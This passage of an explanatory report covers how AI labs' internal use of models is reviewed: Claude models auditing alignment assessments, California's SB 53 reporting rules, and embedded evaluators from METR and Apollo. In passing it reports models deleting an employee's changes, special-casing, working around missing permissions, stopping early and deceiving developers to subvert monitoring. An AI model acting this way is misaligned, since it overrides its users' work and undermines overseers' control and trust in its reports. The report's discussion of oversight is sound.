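The terms of outside review have not improved steadily. In the 2025 review, METR could comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions and found them justified. At OpenAI a year later, the evaluators saw more of the internal systems but could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

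### Reviews written by Claude

Anthropic also uses its own models as reviewers. For example, Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the Opus 4.8 assessment, compared the draft with staff discussions on Slack, and highlighted complaints about the model stopping early.

Claude models have since reviewed the alignment assessments for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, as well as the main risk assessment in Anthropic's August risk report. Each review takes up one or two pages, according to the tables of contents.

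A model can compare a draft with far more staff discussion than a human reviewer would have time to read. This helped in the Opus 4.8 review, which reported a complaint that Anthropic's own list of pilot feedback described more mildly. But the company chooses the reviewing model, writes its instructions and controls what it can see. Mythos Preview could detect a difference between the draft and the Slack messages, but not an incident that nobody had recorded in either.

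These reviews are most helpful when they name a specific omission. General approval from a Claude model adds little, since outsiders can't read the discussions behind it.

### What the law requires

Some information about internal use now goes to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Anthropic lists it among the regimes its compliance framework covers, along with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

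As enacted, SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model getting around oversight. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the state may know more about the risks than customers do.

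The act's threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither deleting an employee's changes nor special-casing would qualify.

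Developers must also publish a transparency report when they make a new frontier model available to outsiders. The act does not require that report to include staff complaints or monitoring rates, and does not require one for a model that stays inside the company. Most of what laboratories publish about ordinary staff use is therefore voluntary.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules on November 30, 2026. His plan would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Regulators could block internal deployment if they considered the risk unacceptable. Unlike SB 53, this would give outsiders a say before staff start using a model.

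### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. They also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, but the incidents during staff use of Mythos Preview support the argument.

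Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

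The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is more independent. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments but can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR can explain publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports instead that Anthropic can require certain redactions.

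Six people can't read everything a large laboratory produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. For pilot use, though, six people could do a good deal by taking a random sample of flagged sessions and checking how Anthropic had described them. They could find out whether the published cases were typical without reading every session.

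OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House in late September with five other companies, including Google, Meta and xAI. Mowshowitz found this plausible and hoped the first phase would lead to the fuller access.

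### The costs and benefits of candor

A laboratory that reports more faults may look worse than one that monitors less. News coverage of the plan for embedded evaluators, for example, opened with incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed. A customer choosing between two models might avoid the one whose card contains alarming anecdotes, even if the other company just didn't publish any.

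Outside evaluators feel some of the same pressure. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is fair, but METR had less reason to investigate whether they were true. CNA reports that laboratories also worry that evaluators working inside a company could take proprietary information to rivals.

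Still, disclosure can benefit the company. Customers who know that a model tends to work around missing permissions can restrict it before something goes wrong, and they may trust the company more the next time it calls a model safe. OpenAI expected other developers to face the same problems with long-running models and hoped its account would help them. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted by Global Security Mag, argues that models going rogue are a business risk in any case, so oversight serves the company's long-term interest.

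How much a company stands to lose by being candid varies from model to model. Anthropic published its most detailed account of reckless behavior for Mythos Preview, which it was not offering to the general public. Candor probably cost it fewer sales there than it would have for a widely sold model, though it may also have given more detail because Mythos Preview behaved worse than most models in early staff use. Requiring every laboratory to publish the number of incidents and the number of sessions it monitored would reduce the penalty for honesty, because no company would stand out just for having counted.
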